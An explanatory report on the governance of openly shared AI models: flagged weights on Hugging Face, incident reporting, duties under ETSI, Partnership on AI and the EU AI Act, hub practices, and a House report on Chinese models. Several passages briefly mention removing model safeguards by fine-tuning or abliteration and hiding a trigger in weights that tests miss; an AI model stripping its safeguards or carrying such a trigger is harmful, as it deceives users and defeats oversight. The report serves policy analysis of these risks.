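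They searched GitHub for the exact names of these models. They also used Hugging Face's metadata to find fine-tuned versions, and searched the code of Spaces, the applications hosted on the site.

| Where the flagged models appeared | Flagged models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that produce software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
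| Fine-tuned models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

One flagged model, a text sentiment classifier, had more than 655,000 downloads. Its name appeared in 82 Spaces and 449 GitHub repositories, including the established projects Spark NLP and Activepieces. Other people had fine-tuned it into 24 more models. A publisher can fix the flaw fairly simply by storing the weights in the safetensors format, but only four of the 24 derivatives were stored this way. If such a simple fix reaches so few copies, corrected weights would probably spread even more slowly.

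Nguyen and colleagues also studied how 1,156 Python files used the flagged models. None of the recurring patterns they extracted included a check of the model's hash or origin. Across five widely used frameworks, they found 553 places where code loaded a flagged model in a way that matched its reported weakness. In 261 of these, the programmer had omitted or disabled an available safeguard, and in another 272 the loading function offered none. Some of the omissions may now be harmless, since recent versions of PyTorch restrict by default what a file can do.

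These figures measure exposure, not successful attacks. A model's name in a program's code does not prove that anyone ran the program, and the most frequently mentioned model was a Hugging Face test file. Earlier research on Hugging Face showed that automatic scanners raise many false alarms, so many of the 16,977 models may be harmless. The figures may also be too low, because the search missed private code and programs that assemble a model's name while running. The study did not cover weak refusals or other hazards in models' behaviour, because the scanner does not look for them.

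A programmer who installs an ordinary software package with a known flaw can get a warning from tools such as npm audit or GitHub's Dependabot. Nguyen and colleagues found no mature equivalent for models. They suggest that the common functions for downloading models should show a warning or require approval when someone requests a flagged model. Many frameworks rely on the same few functions, so changing them could protect many users without each programmer having to learn about model security.

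### Incidents are different from flaws

A flaw is a property of a model or system, while an incident is an event that has happened. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard", whereas Sidhpurwala and colleagues use that word for a model's unexpected behaviour. A database that combined hazards from both sources would have to distinguish the two meanings.

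| Record | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | A security flaw | A loading program runs code hidden in a model file |
| CFE, as proposed | A safety hazard in a model | RetailChat answers more dangerous requests than its card states |
| Incident report | A harmful event | The shop's tool sends a customer's address to a stranger |

One flaw can cause many incidents or none. An incident can also happen without a flaw, for example when a fraudster writes scam messages with a model that is working as intended.

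The AI Incident Database, a public collection that began in 2020, and the OECD's incident monitor both rely heavily on news reports. They show what kinds of harm occur but not how common each kind is, because journalists don't hear about most failures. In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, so that countries could compare incidents. ISO/IEC 25870 also concerns incident data. A shared format would let a regulator combine records from several databases without counting the same event twice.

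The Coalition for Secure AI (2025), an industry group, published a framework for dealing with attacks on AI systems, and a CISA playbook explains how companies can voluntarily share information about security incidents. Some reporting is compulsory under the EU AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and California's SB 53, which requires large developers to report critical safety incidents.

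For openly shared models, an incident report is most useful if it identifies the exact weights. A news story about the leaked address would name the shop and perhaps "an AI chatbot", but probably not RetailChat or the laboratory's model. If ten shops had similar failures with ten differently named copies, the reports would look unrelated. A hash of the model file and a list of its known ancestors would let investigators connect the reports, if each shop had kept that information.

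## Who is responsible for a model after others modify and repost it?

No single document covers everyone who handles an openly shared model. In the running example, the model passes from the laboratory to the fine-tuner, the reposter and then the online shop, and a model hub stores the files. ETSI's security standard would apply much the same rules to a volunteer reposter as to a company, while EU law places no obligations on most people who modify models. Neither defines a role for the hub. If the tool harms a customer, the customer will most likely complain to the shop, which knows the least about how the model was made.

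### Roles and duties

A volunteer who quantises models is probably a Developer under ETSI's definitions, like the laboratory and the fine-tuner. To conform to EN 304 223, the volunteer would have to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, test their plans for incidents and recovery, and keep a separate environment for tuning models. ETSI has no lighter provisions for volunteers.

A hub that only stores and distributes files has no role in the standard. It could become a System Operator if a customer paid it to run a model, because that role includes businesses that deploy models for others under contract. It could also be a dataset's Data Custodian if it controlled who may use the data, though on most hubs the uploader decides that.

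The voluntary *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from the non-profit Partnership on AI, covers everyone in the example. The group first published it in 2023 and later expanded it beyond the original developers. It divides duties among model providers (the laboratory), model adapters (the fine-tuner), hosting services (the hub) and application developers (the shop). The reposter is also an adapter, because that category includes people who optimise models for different hardware. Each duty has one or more primary actors, and many also have a secondary actor that should consider, adapt or support the measure.

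The table applies both documents, and the EU's rules for general-purpose models, to the example.

| Duty | ETSI EN 304 223 | Partnership on AI | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documenting | Laboratory, fine-tuner and probably reposter | Laboratory; fine-tuner and reposter as secondary actors | Laboratory, with large exemptions for open-source models |
| Testing | The same three before release; shop before deployment | Laboratory; the other three as secondary actors | Laboratory, if the model has systemic risk |
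| Signing | Hashes from the same three; no signatures | Laboratory | Nobody |
| Monitoring | Shop must keep logs; monitoring performance is only recommended | Laboratory and shop; hub when it runs the model itself | Laboratory, if the model has systemic risk |
| Withdrawing | Whoever retires a model deletes their own data and settings | Laboratory and hub; fine-tuner and reposter as secondary actors | Laboratory, if the European Commission restricts the model |

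Partnership on AI's division of responsibility is the most practical of the three, but it gives adapters too little responsibility. They are primarily responsible only for safety measures specific to their own use, such as filters. RetailChat's refusal rate on dangerous requests fell from 99% to 91% during fine-tuning, and the adapter who fine-tuned it was the first person who could have measured the drop. Adapters should therefore have primary responsibility for testing the models they modify. They should also have primary responsibility for signing them, because the laboratory cannot vouch for files that other people made.

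### What the EU's open-source exemption removes

Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. A free upload to a hub can count as placing it on the market if it is part of a commercial activity. The European Commission explains how it interprets these rules in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

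Providers of open-source models are exempt from some duties unless the model has *systemic risk*. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic).

| Duty | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Removed | Applies |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Removed | Applies |
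| A representative in the EU, for providers based elsewhere | Removed | Applies |
| A policy on complying with copyright law | Applies | Applies |
| A public summary of the training content | Applies | Applies |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Does not apply | Applies |

To qualify, the laboratory must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. Its licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission (2025) says a licence fails this test if it allows only research, or if it requires companies with more than a certain number of users to sign a separate agreement. A licence may still require credit to the original author. It may also rule out uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, if the restriction is proportionate and doesn't single out particular groups.

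The provider must not make money from access to the model either. Paid licences for commercial users count as monetisation, and so does hosting the model only on a website that carries paid advertising. Collecting personal data from people who download the model also counts, unless the purpose is strictly security. The laboratory could therefore verify users' identities, but it might lose the exemption if it added their addresses to a marketing list.

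The Act's reasoning is that a model is already transparent when its weights and basic information are public. This is only partly true, since weights do not show how the laboratory tested the model or which uses it considers unsuitable. The second exemption in the table covers the document the shop would find most useful, so the shop would depend on whatever the laboratory chose to put on its model card.

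### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who modifies another party's model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative threshold is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

A common estimate of training compute is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

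Suppose the laboratory trained its model of 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. That took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the threshold for a modifier is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The fine-tuner used 40,000 conversations. If each had 1,000 tokens and the model trained on them three times, it processed 120 million tokens, which took about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. This is less than 1/40,000 of the threshold, and the fine-tuner would need over 5 trillion tokens to cross it. Quantising a model normally involves no training, so the reposter is even further below the threshold.

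If the fine-tuner did not know the original model's training compute and could not estimate it, a fixed threshold would apply: a third of 10²³ FLOP for ordinary general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for those with systemic risk. For RetailChat, the threshold would be 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is lower than the relative threshold but still thousands of times the compute the fine-tuner used.

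A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification, including any new training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the modifier, as its new provider, must also notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the risks.

The test is easy to apply, but it measures how much compute a modification used rather than its effect. Researchers removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, and abliteration can remove refusals with little or no further training. Neither would use close to a third of the original model's training compute. The European Commission calls the test indicative, so officials could decide that a modification that used little compute had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. However, the Commission's FAQ says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional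 circumstances" and mentions no trigger other than compute.

The shop could become the model's provider without modifying it. If the laboratory released the model only outside the EU and clearly excluded use in the EU, but the shop built it into a tool for EU customers anyway, officials would treat the shop as the provider. The shop would then have to supply documents about training it had never seen. A buyer should check the licence for an EU exclusion first.

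The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

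### What hubs have to do, and what they do

A hub is not the provider of the models that other people upload. In an example from the European Commission, a developer who uploads a model to another company's repository is the model's provider. A hub with users in the EU probably has duties under the Digital Services Act, which requires hosting services to let people report illegal content and to explain removals. But a model that refuses too few dangerous requests is not necessarily illegal, so these duties would seldom help the shop.

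On Hugging Face, a publisher can *gate* a model, so that people must share their contact details and accept the publisher's terms before they download it. The publisher can approve requests automatically or one at a time. The gate applies only to that repository, so anyone who downloads the model can upload an ungated copy elsewhere. Doing so breaches the terms, but no technical barrier prevents it.

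Hubs also remove material. In May 2025 Civitai, a hub used mainly for image models, banned models made to depict real people. Hugging Face lets users report a repository, but in 2024 Sidhpurwala and colleagues found that its documentation did not let outsiders examine how it handled reports or why. Each report also automatically opened a public discussion, which suits a complaint about a misleading model card but not a security flaw that the publisher needs time to fix.

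A security warning does not necessarily lead to removal, which is partly reasonable because scanners raise many false alarms. But each downloader must then decide whether to trust the file, and may never see the warning if a program fetches it.

Partnership on AI suggests that hubs use structured report forms, check whether a model's documentation is complete and interpret licences consistently. Hubs could also review some models before publishing them, though the group acknowledges that developers who release frequent updates would have to wait and that a hub that approved each model might start to look like a publisher instead of a neutral platform. It also notes that penalties depend on user accounts, so they work better against people who upload models than against those who download them.

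Any rule for hubs should distinguish between storing models and running them, because a hub that runs a model for its users can watch for misuse and cut off an account.

### When support ends

A model can keep circulating after a company deletes it from a hub. In August 2024 Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image model, from Hugging Face. Programs that downloaded the file from Runway's address failed until someone changed them, but other users soon put copies back online, so people could still get the model.

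Partnership on AI recommends that laboratories and hubs set criteria for when to stop hosting a model or tighten its licence. It concedes that a developer cannot shut down the systems that others have built on released weights. A new licence also usually cannot revoke permissions that people already received under an open-source licence.

For most users, the more common problem is probably a publisher who loses interest without saying so. Sidhpurwala and colleagues noted an "apparent absence" of processes for a model's life cycle and ownership. Few publishers appear to state how long they will support a model, though nobody seems to have counted. ETSI's rule on security updates sets no minimum period.

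EU law does not fill this gap. The European Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same large training run as one model, so versions 2.1 and 2.2 of the laboratory's chat model could count as the same model. The provider's duties continue throughout the model's lifecycle. But for an exempt open-source model, those duties are mainly the copyright policy and the training summary, and the laboratory could meet both without ever answering a report about a flaw.

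The Cyber Resilience Act sets a firmer rule for ordinary software. Manufacturers of digital products must deal with vulnerabilities for a support period, normally at least five years, and tell buyers when it ends. Five years would be unrealistic for a free model that one person maintains, but that person could still give an end date. The fine-tuner could write on RetailChat's card: "I will answer reports until 31 December 2027. After that, treat this model as unmaintained." The shop could then plan a replacement, and the hub could automatically mark the model as unmaintained when the date passed.

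### The House report on Chinese models

Two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, have proposed restricting models by country of origin. They published a report on Chinese open-weight models on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation. The report warns that someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing where it came from (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). It compares the models with network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to replace.

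The companies in the investigation resemble the online shop on a larger scale. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, including one that powers an assistant for guests and hosts and another that summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one, so they had no supplier they could hold to a contract, and their financial accounts would not show which models they used.

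The report's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, a standard for where models come from, an AI bill of materials and systematic evaluation of Chinese models, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The chairs would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

Their best argument for a ban is that ordinary tests may miss some differences in a model's behaviour. If a developer had hidden a trigger in the weights, a power company could run thousands of test prompts without finding it. Where a single failure could be disastrous and no test can rule it out, it is reasonable to consider who made the model and who has power over them.

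Excluding models by origin works less well outside such cases. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that many of the most capable open-weight models are Chinese. A broad ban would therefore leave companies with weaker or more expensive choices. DoorDash estimated that replacing one embedded model could take six months. Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quotes Chinese industry experts who call the inquiry political and say it will raise costs for American companies and consumers. The Chinese state runs the newspaper, which has an obvious interest, but the House report's findings on price support the experts' point about costs.

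A ban on Chinese models also has to define what counts as one. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face. If an American fine-tuner had based RetailChat on Qwen and left this off the model card, the shop could break the ban without knowing it. Most of the burden would fall on companies that keep careful records, and a company that doesn't could truthfully say it didn't know where its model came from.

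Some of the risk does not depend on where a model comes from. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this substantially reduces the chance of sending user data to China. People can also strip the safeguards from an American open model, and rules for federal contractors would not deter a fraudster. For an ordinary shop, a record of which models a model was built from and a test of the exact file would be more useful than a list of banned countries. The chairs' proposals for a bill of materials and systematic evaluation would help with both, whether or not Congress adopts the ban.

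### Should volunteers and hubs have duties?

The case against new duties is that much open development depends on people who gain little from it. A volunteer who quantises models for strangers might stop if the law required an incident plan and a security assessment. Users would then have fewer models that run on cheap machines, or would get them from anonymous accounts that ignore the rules. An article in War on the Rocks warns that each added compliance requirement could push developers towards less regulated alternatives, possibly including services hosted in China that do no screening.

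The case for them is that when the law exempts everyone in the middle of the chain, the risk passes to the shop, which cannot find out what the reposter did unless the reposter tells it. The same article calls for a basic legal framework for accountability when an attack succeeds. A shop can reasonably be expected to test its own tool, but it cannot reconstruct a compiler setting or a missing parent model by testing.

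Both arguments are sound, but they concern different kinds of duty. Many volunteers would stop sharing models if they had to guarantee safety, but not if they only had to state what they did, because they already know that. The reposter could name the parent file, attach the quantisation recipe and write "not tested" in a few minutes, and a program could fill in most of this. The law could protect volunteers who do this honestly from liability for flaws inherited from the parent model.

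Hubs should do more, because they can build a check once and apply it to every upload. Hugging Face could refuse to publish a derivative until the uploader names its parent model or declares the parent unknown. It could also attach a warning about the laboratory's model to every listed descendant. Neither measure requires staff to judge whether a model is acceptable, so the worry about becoming a publisher applies less here. Some uploaders would enter false information, but the hub would then at least have grounds to remove the file.

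Stricter checks could apply only to widely used models. In the study of AI bills of materials on Hugging Face, roughly 3% of models (97,940 of about 2.9 million) had more than 100 downloads. A rule with that cut-off would exempt most hobbyists. It would have to combine downloads across copies of a model, or a publisher could avoid it by spreading one model over several accounts. A dangerous model could still do harm before it reached the limit.
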